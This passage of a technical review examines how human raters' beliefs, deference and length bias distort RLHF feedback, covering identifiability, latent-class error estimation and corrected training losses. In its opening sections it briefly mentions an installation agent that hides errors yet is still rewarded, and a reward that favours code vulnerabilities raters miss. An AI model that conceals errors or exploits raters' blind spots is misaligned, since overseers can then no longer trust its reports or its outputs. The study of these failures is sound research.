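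The raters' beliefs therefore need to vary, but they don't need to be accurate. Lang and Forré give an example in which an evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. Because the evaluator never believes a vulnerability is present, we can't infer from the ratings how the evaluator values one, and a system that rewards vulnerabilities would fit the ratings perfectly. Adding a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices solves the problem, even though the evaluator still misses the first one.

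Background knowledge can replace missing ratings. In another of their examples, a child's ratings of four stories show how much the child likes rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Three stories are enough if the developer already knows that the values the child places on scariness and moral lessons are exact opposites. These calculations use numerical ratings. Choices show only the differences between ratings, so they generally require at least one more example for comparison.

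Lang and colleagues tested the same idea on their two installation tasks, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best policy in any of four settings, while a version that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained. In the CUDA task, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the ratings only show the average value of the two kinds of success, and a learner could still conclude that hiding errors is good.

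### Writing down what raters believe

The main objection to this approach is that nobody can write down a rater's beliefs. Even the list of features is unknown, and each rater may believe something different about each output. Lang and Forré accept that knowing the true belief model may be unrealistic.

Approximate knowledge of the rater's beliefs can be enough. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the estimated values. How small the errors in the beliefs must be depends on how varied the beliefs are. Suppose tidy logs still produce the beliefs (1, 0.8), but half-tidy logs now produce (0.5, 0.45). The ratings are 5 and 2.75, which correctly imply that tidiness is worth 1 and correctness 5. If the developer assumes 0.43 instead of 0.45, the estimated worth of correctness rises to 8.3 and that of tidiness falls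 to −1.7. The wrong belief model fits both ratings perfectly, so the developer could not detect the error from them.

Lang and Forré reply to the objection by replacing the true belief model with one that covers it. A model covers the true one if, for any worths the rater might have, it can reproduce both the true values and the ratings. If the covering model is also complete, any worths in it that fit the ratings give the right value for every output, so the developer does not need to know the rater's own features.

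Suppose the rater thinks of correctness as a single feature, while the developer's model splits it into handling ordinary inputs and handling unusual ones. If the rater's idea of correctness is the average of the two, and the rater's beliefs about it average in the same way, the finer model covers the rater's, because giving each half a worth of 2.5 has the same effect as giving correctness a worth of 5. But the developer now has three worths to estimate instead of two, and needs more varied ratings to do it. A covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers.

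Background knowledge can reduce that ambiguity too. In an example based on the robot hand, a rater watches from below as a hand moves around a small grid and presses a button. Mirror-image positions look the same from below, so a model that allows them different rewards leaves some ambiguity. The ambiguity disappears if the developer assumes that mirror-image positions have the same reward.

Lang and Forré propose obtaining a covering model in practice by using the internal representations of a large AI model as the features. They draw on research with sparse autoencoders, small networks that translate a language model's internal activity into concepts people can recognize. If a similar translation could recover both the rater's concepts and the rater's beliefs, the AI model would cover the rater's belief model without anyone having to list what the rater thinks.

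This is a reasonable research proposal, but it does not yet answer the objection. The paper is theoretical and does not build such a model. An AI model could represent that the hand is in front of the ball without representing the rater's mistaken belief that the hand has grasped it, and covering requires both. A good fit to the ratings would not establish covering, as the example with 0.43 shows.

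### Checking an answer after seeing it

Raters' beliefs also depend on what they know about the AI that produced the output. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. They first estimated how likely each choice was to be correct, then revised their estimate after reading an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew was usually right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI and gave a final estimate.

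GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, participants were right on 74%, so they would have done slightly better by always accepting its answer. Half of them also received research questions GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. This group scored 73%, which was not significantly different. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

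Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing research, even when the answer was wrong. Many treated a failure to find contradictory evidence as support. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use.

It can be reasonable to grow more confident in an answer after searching for errors and finding none. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. If the research finds no problem, the chance that the answer is right rises to 81%. But confidence in the wrong answers that the research exposes would fall to zero, so average confidence in all wrong answers would fall from 75% to 57%. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose, which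 suggests that participants gave too much weight to supporting evidence or too little to a lack of it.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor information that supports what one already believes. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer before doing research, so no comparison group interpreted the same evidence without it. Misleading sources or a lack of expertise could also have led people toward the wrong answer.

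Recchia and colleagues also question an earlier, more encouraging result. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. They suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and propose the simpler explanation that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

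A short calculation shows how well that strategy can work. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses on the others, while the model gets 60% right whether or not the person knows the answer. The person alone scores 47.5% and the model 60%. If the person answers the questions they know and uses the model's answers for the rest, the score is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60, or 72%, even though the person never detects a mistake on a question they couldn't already answer. If a better model gets every question the person knows right and still gets 60% of the others, it scores 72% alone, and the person adds nothing.

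The transcripts partly support this explanation. On a test of factual knowledge, people sent the model an average of 4.52 messages when they answered correctly and 5.60 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, but harder questions could have caused both the longer conversations and the mistakes. On a second test, about long stories that participants had no time to read in full, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. Recchia and colleagues point out that answering from one's own knowledge wouldn't have helped there, so their explanation doesn't account for the gains on that test.

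In a separate, preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-3.5, an older model. Half of them also saw an argument for each possible answer. Those who saw no arguments got 69% right, compared with 75% for the model alone. Those who saw the arguments got 73% right, which was not significantly different from the model's score. Both experiments tested simple kinds of help with non-experts, so they provide little evidence about expert raters or more elaborate methods, such as full debates between models.

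Deference is also a problem for belief models. If raters think that every answer they can't check has a 75% chance of being right, that belief adds the same amount to each answer's rating and cancels when those answers are compared. Their choices between these answers therefore don't show how much they value correctness, even if we know their beliefs exactly.

### Beliefs about what an agent can do

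A rater may also judge an action by what they expect the agent to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is the better choice if the car drives excellently, but not if it drives poorly.

Suppose reaching the destination by the cliff road is worth 1, falling off is worth −1 and taking the long road is worth 0. A rater who thinks the car will stay on the road 90% of the time values the cliff road at 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, and prefers it to the long road. If the trained car would actually fall off 60% of the time, the cliff road is worth −0.2. The rater saw everything in the video correctly but gave feedback that makes the car worse.

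Dandekar and colleagues limit how much damage such a mistake can do. If the rater misjudges the value of one action by $\delta$, the trained policy loses at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step it lies in the future. With an error of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is at most 2. The result assumes that raters compare single actions without random mistakes and that the policy follows all their choices.

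They also simulated raters who were wrong about how often an agent on a grid with cliffs would move at random. When the agent never moved at random, it earned an average of 7.92 if the rater knew this, but 1.71 if the rater expected random moves 30% of the time. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness, but at 10% the agent did better when the rater assumed it made no random moves.

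In one experiment, one group of people watched a simulated car drive safely, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. All of them then chose between 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one clip was faster and the other more cautious. People who had seen the crash chose more cautiously than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). If one person is drawn at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the person who saw the crash chose more cautiously is 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other person did. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

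The evidence is limited because only 146 of 259 participants passed the quality checks, the final comparison used 46 in each group, and the analysis kept only answers given with extreme confidence. People who saw the crash also wrote more critical comments about the car's skills, which suggests the video changed their view of the car. But the video may also have made them more worried about driving in general.

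Whether these choices contain an error depends on the instructions. If raters must say which clip shows better driving, a crash in another video is irrelevant. Dandekar and colleagues told participants that their choices would help improve the car, which makes its abilities relevant. A low opinion of the car then leads to an error only if that opinion is wrong. The researchers recommend showing raters how the current agent behaves before asking for feedback, and they warn that the examples must be representative, because a flattering selection would also change the ratings.

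## What ratings alone can reveal about their own errors

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that developers cannot estimate raters' bias toward long answers from the ratings alone by adding a length term to the Bradley–Terry model if every answer has its own unknown quality. In statistical terms, the length bias in this model is not identified, which means that even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine it.

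### Why comparisons cannot separate quality from length bias

When a rater sees answer A first and answer B second, the model gives the chance of choosing A as

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[\theta_A-\theta_B+c(x_A-x_B)+\kappa]}}$$

Here $\theta$ is an answer's true quality, $x$ is its length (1 for long and 0 for short), $c$ is the bonus raters give for length, and $\kappa$ is the advantage of appearing first.

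Now pick any number $\delta$, add $\delta x$ to the quality of every answer and subtract $\delta$ from the length bonus. The expression in square brackets becomes

$$\theta_A-\theta_B+\delta(x_A-x_B)+c(x_A-x_B)-\delta(x_A-x_B)+\kappa$$

The terms with $\delta$ cancel, so every comparison has the same probability as before. Since $\delta$ can be any number, any length bonus fits the ratings equally well, including zero or a negative one.

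For example, these three accounts of four answers predict exactly the same choices:

| Answer | Quality if $c=0$ | Quality if $c=1$ | Quality if $c=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (long) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B (short) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C (long) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| D (short) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With no position effect, A beats B 62% of the time and B beats D 88% of the time in every column. But the best answer is A in the first column and B in the other two. The worst is D in the first two columns and C in the last.

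The ratings identify gaps in apparent quality, which is $\theta+cx$. They also identify the position effect, because the same two answers can appear in either order. If A wins 73% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the log-odds are 1 and 0. The gap in apparent quality is their average, 0.5, and the position effect is half their difference, also 0.5.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues checked the result on 48 pools of answers judged by language models. They tried a range of values for the length bonus, refitted the qualities each time and measured how well the model explained the choices. The fit was the same to four decimal places for every value, even when they increased the number of comparisons per pool from 240 to 6,320. The algebra guarantees this outcome, so the experiment illustrates the result more than it tests it.

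All the judges in the study were language models, but the proof applies equally to people because it uses only the formula and no facts about the judges. A more realistic formula for human raters would usually have more unknowns, which makes identification harder. The researchers acknowledge that the result would not surprise a psychometrician, but they object that people who correct AI judges for length report the bias as if they had measured it.

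### What a correction assumes

Software that fits this model still produces a single estimate of the length bonus, because developers usually add a prior, which favors small values. If $\phi$ is the apparent quality of each answer, the estimate is

$$\hat c=\frac{\lambda N\operatorname{cov}(\phi,x)}{\lambda N\operatorname{var}(x)+1/\tau^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $\lambda$ sets how strongly the prior pulls qualities together, and $\tau$ sets how large a bonus it allows. In the table, apparent quality is the first column, and long answers average 1 point more than short ones. The covariance and the variance are both 0.25. With the study's usual settings, $\lambda=1$ and $1/\tau^2=0.1$, the estimate is 1/1.1, or 0.91.

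Under this prior, almost the whole gap in ratings between long and short answers counts as bias. That is right if long and short answers are equally good on average, but if the long ones are better, the correction removes a real difference in quality.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues found both outcomes. In one test, they assembled overviews of the Moon from true and false statements and added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to about half of them, so that length had almost no relation to quality. Correcting for length then helped five of the cheaper judges find the five best answers out of 30. The share of those best answers they found rose by 20 to 32 percentage points, and for one Llama model it rose from 50% to 82%.

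On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, the same kind of correction lowered the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%. Longer summaries had higher human scores there, so the correction penalized summaries that people had rated well. Those scores may themselves be biased by length, in which case part of the drop comes from errors in the scores and not from harm done by the correction.

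The study's most impressive gain came from LLMBar, a benchmark that includes pairs in which the worse answer looks more attractive. On one group of these pairs, correcting GPT-4o-mini's choices for length and formatting raised its agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86%. But the researchers used those labels to fit the correction. The result shows that GPT-4o-mini's preference for length was misleading on these pairs, but it doesn't show that the researchers could have discovered this from the model's choices alone.

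In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between length and true quality rose, and it became harmful at a correlation somewhere between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup. A developer can't calculate that correlation without knowing the true quality.

### Showing the same content at two lengths

The developer can identify the length bonus by asking raters to compare a long and a short version of the same content. If both versions have the same true quality, the quality terms cancel and the expression in brackets reduces to

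$$c(x_{\text{long}}-x_{\text{short}})+\kappa$$

If position has no effect and the long version wins 73% of the time, the length bonus is 1, and only the middle column of the earlier table remains.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested this by writing each set of statements in a terse and a padded version. They measured the evidence about the bonus in nats, where a difference of 1 means the data are 2.7 times as probable under one value of the bonus as under another. Across the range of values they tried, eight sets of statements gave 10.8 nats and 40 sets gave 172.7. When they analyzed the same choices as if each version had its own quality, the evidence fell to zero.

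The extra information therefore comes from knowing that the two versions are equally good. This is harder to ensure with ordinary answers, because extra words tend to add content, as they did in the experiments with rewritten answers and legal documents. A bonus measured with one kind of padding also may not apply to another. When the content was equal, GPT-4o-mini always chose the version with authoritative elaboration, but obvious filler counted against an answer.

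### Why a reward model can appear to separate them

Some statistical models can estimate length bias without paired versions of an answer because they don't include a separate quality term for each answer. Arena's leaderboard, for example, assigns a single strength to all of an AI model's answers, which vary in length, so it can estimate a length effect. This estimate measures bias only if an AI model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones.

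A reward model that calculates quality from features of the text relies on a similar assumption. Suppose answers with five correct facts score 5 at 100 words and 6 at 200 words. A model in which quality depends only on the number of facts will attribute the extra point to length bias. If the longer answers explain the facts better, a model that includes explanation in quality will fit the same scores with no length bias.

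With a large neural network, the developer does not have to choose features in advance, but this makes quality and bias harder to separate. Length is a function of the text, so a flexible network can put the effect of length in either the "quality" part of the score or the "bias" part. If the developer forces the quality part to be uncorrelated with length, that rule determines the split, and it is the same assumption as in the prior.

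Testing the reward model on new choices cannot show which split is correct, since both predict the same choices. Even when the right answer is identifiable in principle, test accuracy can reveal little, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward models on 52,326 simulated preferences about robot behavior. In a feeding task, the reward model correctly predicted 97.6% of the test choices, but a robot trained with it succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward.

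In most of a reward model's training examples, a spoon approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to favor moving the spoon toward the back of the head instead of keeping it close to the mouth. Examples with the spoon behind the head could have exposed that mistake. Adding ordinary comparisons would not expose length bias.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

For factual questions, a developer can try to estimate raters' mistakes from how often they agree. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a method for this that is still a standard tool for combining labels, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). It assumes that each output belongs to one true class, such as good or bad, and that each rater has a fixed chance of giving each label to outputs of each class. The probability of a set of labels $y_1,\ldots,y_M$ from $M$ raters is then

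$$P(y_1,\ldots,y_M)=\sum_k P(k)\prod_{m=1}^{M}P(y_m\mid k)$$

where $k$ is the true class. If 20% of outputs are bad, and three raters each flag 80% of the bad outputs and 10% of the good ones, the chance that all three flag an output is 0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.1³, or 10.32%.

The method infers the error rates from the labels. Out of 10,000 outputs, these raters would each flag 2,400, any two of them would both flag 1,360, and all three would flag 1,032. If their flags were unrelated, two raters would both flag only 576. The method attributes the excess to the bad outputs, which all the raters tend to flag.

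Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, worked out the calculation for three raters. It is simplest when the three are equally accurate. Let $p_1$ be the share of outputs that one rater flags, $p_2$ the share that a given pair both flag, and $p_3$ the share that all three flag. The share of bad outputs, $\rho$, satisfies

$$\frac{p_3-3p_1p_2+2p_1^3}{(p_2-p_1^2)^{3/2}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}-\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

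With shares of 0.24, 0.136 and 0.1032, the left side is 1.5. The right side is also 1.5 when $\rho$ is 0.2, because it is then 2 − 0.5. The error rates follow from

$$\text{share of bad outputs caught}=p_1+\sqrt{p_2-p_1^2}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

$$\text{false alarm rate}=p_1-\sqrt{p_2-p_1^2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

These give 0.24 + 0.28 × 2, or 80%, and 0.24 − 0.28 × 0.5, or 10%, so the developer has recovered every error rate without checking any outputs.

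With more raters or more classes, a computer does this by repeated approximation. It guesses the error rates, uses them to calculate how likely each output is to be bad, recalculates the error rates from those probabilities, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates barely change.

### What the method needs

There must be enough raters to provide at least as many independent counts as there are unknowns. Three raters produce eight possible patterns of flags, which give seven independent counts because the total is fixed. There are also seven unknowns: the share of bad outputs and two error rates for each rater.

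Estimating raters' error rates from ratings alone requires assuming that raters flag bad outputs more often than good ones. Without that assumption, a batch in which 20% of outputs are bad and raters flag 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones could produce the same counts as a batch in which 80% are bad and raters flag 10% of the bad ones and 80% of the good ones.

Each rater's error rates must also be the same for every output of a given class. This assumption fails if some bugs are obvious and others are subtle. Researchers have added item difficulty to the model, but *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that it is unclear whether these larger models can be identified from the data.

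Most importantly, the raters' errors must be independent given the truth. Among bad outputs, knowing that one rater missed the flaw must not change the chance that another missed it. If two raters each catch 80% of bad outputs, both should catch the flaw in 64% of them. The method treats all agreement beyond chance as a sign of accuracy, so any agreement that has another cause makes the raters look more accurate than they are. With three raters, the ratings alone can't test this assumption, because the method needs all seven counts to estimate its seven unknowns.

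A design that Hui and Walter published in 1980 needs only two raters, but they must rate two batches of outputs. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, explain how the counting works. Each batch gives three independent counts, for a total of six, and there are six unknowns, two for each rater and one for each batch. The chance that both raters flag an output in batch $i$ is

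$$P_i(\text{both flag})=\rho_i\,s_1s_2+(1-\rho_i)\,f_1f_2$$

where $s$ is the share of bad outputs a rater catches and $f$ is the rater's false alarm rate. If both raters catch 80% and have false alarm rates of 10%, they both flag 26.2% of a batch in which 40% of outputs are bad, and 7.3% of a batch in which 10% are bad. More generally, *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives the minimum number of batches for $R$ raters as $R/(2^{R-1}-1)$, which is two for two raters and one for three.

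*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions of this design. The batches must contain different shares of bad outputs, since two batches with the same share would only repeat the same counts. Each rater's error rates must be the same in both batches. This assumption could fail if a developer compares answers from an old model and a new one, because if the new model's mistakes are subtler, raters will catch a smaller share of them. The raters' errors must again be independent given the truth.

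### When every rater misses the same flaw

Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are bad, but 10 of those have flaws that no rater can see. Three raters all flag the 10 visible failures and approve everything else. The shares $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are all 0.1, so the left side of the equation for $\rho$ is 0.072/0.027, or 2.67. This matches a $\rho$ of 0.1, because 3 − 0.33 is also 2.67. The formulas then give a catch rate of 0.1 + 0.3 × 3, or 100%, and a false alarm rate of 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.33, or zero.

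If 20% of the outputs are bad and the raters all miss the same half of them, the method reports that 10% are bad and that the raters made no mistakes. The model fits the ratings perfectly, and adding a hundred raters who miss the same outputs would not change the result.

Real data can mislead the method in the same direction. Pepe and Janes applied it to three hearing tests on 666 subjects whose actual hearing was known from a more reliable measurement:

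| | Actual | Estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Share with impaired hearing | 42% | 54% |
| Impaired cases caught by each test | 66%, 63%, 75% | 84%, 76%, 90% |
| False alarm rate of each test | 40%, 36%, 54% | 13%, 13%, 31% |
| Impaired when all three tests are positive | 63% | 99% |
| Impaired when all three tests are negative | 23% | 1% |

The tests tended to make the same mistakes, and the method counted this agreement as evidence of accuracy. It estimated that a subject with three negative tests had almost no chance of impaired hearing, but nearly a quarter of these subjects had it. This result, in the last row, matters most for ratings because developers often treat unanimous approval as proof of quality.

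With four or more raters, a developer can try to detect shared errors, though the usual checks work badly. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four medical tests, two of which made related errors, in 504 setups. Three standard checks identified the related pair only 10% to 12% of the time. They flagged the other two tests, whose errors were independent, 50% to 65% of the time. A likely reason is that the model's definition of "diseased" shifts to match the two tests that agree most, which leaves the agreement between the other two unexplained.

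One remedy is to include shared errors in the model, but the estimates then depend on which errors the analyst includes. In an example with 200 subjects and three tests, Lewis and Torgerson estimated that 36.2% had the disease when they allowed two of the tests to make related errors. When they assumed the tests' errors were independent, the estimate fell to 18.3%.

Researchers have begun to build such models for AI judges. *CARE* (2026) includes hidden factors, such as verbosity or formality, that affect several judges at once, and *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models links between judges that share prompts or failures. Both are more realistic than assuming that judges err independently. But if every judge responds to verbosity and quality in the same proportions, the two produce a single pattern in the scores, and no method can separate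 them without outside information. Even when judges differ enough to reveal two patterns, the scores alone cannot establish which one is quality.

### Values and mistakes

Length bias and hidden flaws are cases of a broader problem, which is that people's behavior depends on both what they want and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person values, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behavior $\pi$. The planner includes every bias and error of reasoning. Their theorem is that for any behavior and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them:

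$$\text{for every } \pi \text{ and } R \text{, there is a } p \text{ such that } p(R)=\pi$$

To prove this, let the planner be a rule that produces the behavior $\pi$ whatever the person values. The theorem holds even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so observing more behavior cannot help.

Suppose a rater always picks the longer answer. The rater may value length and choose correctly, value brevity and get every choice wrong, or have no preference and follow a habit. The ratings would be the same in all three cases.

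Choosing the simplest explanation of the ratings probably won't identify what the rater values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Reversing both takes only two minus signs, so a rater who seeks quality competently is about as simple to describe as one who seeks bad answers and always fails. The explanation in which the rater has no values is among the simplest. A realistic account of a person's values and biases is probably much longer, although Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point only informally.

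People infer one another's values every day. The researchers argue that this is consistent with the theorem because people share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake, and these assumptions do not come from observing behavior. In ratings, one such assumption is that when a reviewer changes a verdict after seeing the test log, the first verdict was the mistaken one.

Instructions can supply some of the missing information, because a factual question already defines what counts as a mistake. The theorem matters more when developers try to learn what people would want if they reasoned better, because the developers must then decide which choices count as errors.

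### When a nearly right model of the rater is enough

The theorem allows any planner, however strange. But developers usually assume a particular model of how people choose, and they need to know how much harm a small mistake in that model can do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, for settings where people demonstrate a task, such as steering a spacecraft, and a computer infers their goal.

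Their first, discouraging result is that when actions can vary continuously, there is always some possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose values the computer gets badly wrong. The error can be more than half the largest possible error. To construct this person, the researchers alter the model's behavior only at the exact actions in the dataset, which are a tiny part of everything the person might do but are the computer's only data. The researchers consider such a person unlikely to exist. The construction also does not carry over directly to ordinary comparisons, because a choice between two answers has only two outcomes.

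Their second result sets a limit on the damage under a further condition:

$$\text{expected squared error in the inferred values}\le\frac{2}{c}\times D$$

Here $D$ measures how far the assumed model's predictions are from the person's actual behavior. The number $c$, unrelated to the length bonus, measures how sharply the probability of the observed behavior changes with the person's values. If $D$ is 0.002 and $c$ is 0.1, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most 0.2. Halving $D$ halves the bound on the squared error.

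Experiments supported the second result. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, overestimated their control or were still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft landing game, trained a program to imitate them, and treated the program's behavior as the true human behavior. The players tended to crash because they didn't allow enough for gravity. The computer's estimate of where the player was trying to land improved steadily as its assumed model of the player came closer to this behavior. But the only unknown was the position of the landing pad, which is much simpler than what a rater wants from an essay.

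This is good evidence that a model of human behavior does not have to be perfect. But it does not solve the identification problem, because the researchers assumed that the data would reveal the person's values if the model were right. If no rater can see a flaw, their choices don't depend on how much they would mind it, so $c$ is zero and the bound is infinite. When choices depend only slightly on a value, $c$ is small and minor errors can have large effects. For example, assuming a belief of 0.43 instead of 0.45 changed the estimated worth of correct code from 5 to 8.3.

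Developers also need the true values to calculate $D$. In the table of four answers, suppose the middle column is right, so A has a quality of 2, B has a quality of 2.5, and raters give long answers a bonus of 1. A model that ignores length bias would predict that A wins 38% of the time, but A wins 62% of the time, which gives a $D$ of 0.12. A developer who doesn't know the true qualities can fit the 62% exactly by setting A's quality to 3, and would conclude that the model has no error.

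### Measurements that add information

Developers can escape these limits by collecting something other than more ratings of the same kind:

| Addition | What it can reveal | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized order, length or tone | How much raters favor that feature | The change does not affect true quality |
| An instrument | How much random error weakens a measured relationship | The instrument's errors are unrelated to those in the rating |
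| An independent measurement | How often raters miss flaws | The two methods miss flaws for different reasons |
| A checked subset | Raters' actual errors, including missed flaws | The check is reliable and the sample resembles the other outputs |

An instrument is a second variable that tracks true quality but does not share the rating's errors. In the earlier example, random error reduced the estimated effect of one quality point on returning users from 10 percentage points to 8. Suppose a second person rates the same answers independently, and this second rating is used as the instrument. Its covariance with the share of returning users is 40, and its covariance with the first rating is 4, the variance of true quality. Dividing 40 by 4 gives the correct effect of 10. If the second rater makes exactly the same errors as the first, the covariance between the ratings is 5 and the estimate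 is 8 again.

An independent measurement can also reveal the flaws that reviewers cannot see in the example of 100 outputs. Suppose automated tests catch 60% of bad programs, whether or not a reviewer could see the flaw, and never reject a good one. Six of the ten programs that reviewers flagged would fail the tests, as would six that reviewers approved. Since reviewers caught only half of the programs that failed, the developer can estimate their miss rate at 50%, which is correct. If the tests found only the kinds of bugs that reviewers also notice, six flagged programs would fail and no others, and the reviewers would still appear to have missed nothing. A checked subset does not require independent errors because it establishes the true quality of a sample directly.

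## Correcting a reward model with a checked subset

A checked subset lets a developer compare ordinary ratings with the true quality of the same outputs. If the comparison shows how often raters approve bad outputs and reject good ones, the developer can correct for similar mistakes in the rest of the ratings.

### Correcting an average

Suppose raters approve 70% of a model's answers, and the developer wants to know what share is correct. In the checked subset, raters approve 95% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Their false alarm rate $a$ is therefore 5% and their miss rate $m$ is 40%. If a share $\theta$ of all answers is correct, raters should approve $0.95\,\theta+0.40\,(1-\theta)$ of them. Setting this equal to 0.70 and solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

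$$\theta=\frac{\text{share approved}-m}{1-a-m}=\frac{0.70-0.40}{0.95-0.40}\approx 0.55$$

About 55% of the answers are correct, although raters approved 70%.

The result depends heavily on the estimated error rates, as Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. If the true miss rate were 45%, the same calculation would give 50%. Errors of that size are normal in small samples. A random check of 200 answers would include about 90 wrong ones, and a miss rate estimated from those is typically off by 5 percentage points.

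With 200 random checks, the corrected figure is typically off by 4.7 points. The developer could do better by ignoring the ratings and reporting the share of the 200 checked answers that are correct, which is typically off by 3.5 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when the checked subset has a different mix of good and bad answers from the full set, for example because the developer deliberately looked for mistakes.

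### Correcting the training signal

A reward model needs more than a corrected average, because it has to learn which answers are good. Suppose it gives each answer a probability of being good. Ordinary training treats every approved answer as good, with a penalty of $L_{\text{good}}$, and every rejected one as bad, with a penalty of $L_{\text{bad}}$. The developer wants corrected penalties, $\hat L_{\text{approved}}$ and $\hat L_{\text{rejected}}$, that average out to the right value despite the raters' mistakes. For good and bad answers respectively, this requires

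$$(1-a)\,\hat L_{\text{approved}}+a\,\hat L_{\text{rejected}}=L_{\text{good}}$$

$$m\,\hat L_{\text{approved}}+(1-m)\,\hat L_{\text{rejected}}=L_{\text{bad}}$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$\hat L_{\text{approved}}=\frac{(1-m)\,L_{\text{good}}-a\,L_{\text{bad}}}{1-a-m}\qquad \hat L_{\text{rejected}}=\frac{(1-a)\,L_{\text{bad}}-m\,L_{\text{good}}}{1-a-m}$$

If the reward model gives an answer an 80% chance of being good, the ordinary penalties are 0.223 for an approval and 1.609 for a rejection. With the error rates above, the corrected penalties are 0.097 and 2.618. If the answer really is good, raters approve it 95% of the time, so the average corrected penalty is 0.95 × 0.097 + 0.05 × 2.618, or 0.223, the same as if raters made no mistakes. The correction raises the penalty for a rejection because these raters seldom reject a good answer.

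*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) credits this method to a 2013 paper by Natarajan and colleagues, and notes that most such methods require known error rates. The correction that Chowdhury and colleagues use for flipped choices is the special case in which both error rates are equal. *Robust Deep Ordinal Regression Under Label Noise* (2019) extends the method to scores on a scale. The developer then needs a full table of how often an answer that deserves each grade receives every other grade.

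The correction becomes expensive when raters are unreliable. If both error rates are 40%, the denominator is 0.2 and the weights become 3 and −2:

$$\hat L_{\text{approved}}=3\,L_{\text{good}}-2\,L_{\text{bad}}$$

For the same answer, the corrected penalties are −2.55 for an approval and 4.38 for a rejection. They still average 0.223 if the answer is good, but they are 6.93 apart, compared with 1.39 for the ordinary penalties. Their variance is therefore 25 times as large.

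The negative weight can also make training unstable. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that a corrected penalty can be negative even when the ordinary one never is. In this example, raising the predicted probability for an approved answer from 80% to 99% lowers its penalty from −2.55 to −9.18, and the penalty has no lower limit. With many ratings of similar answers, rejections offset this effect. But a large reward model that sees only one rating per answer can keep lowering its penalty by memorizing the ratings, including the mistaken ones.

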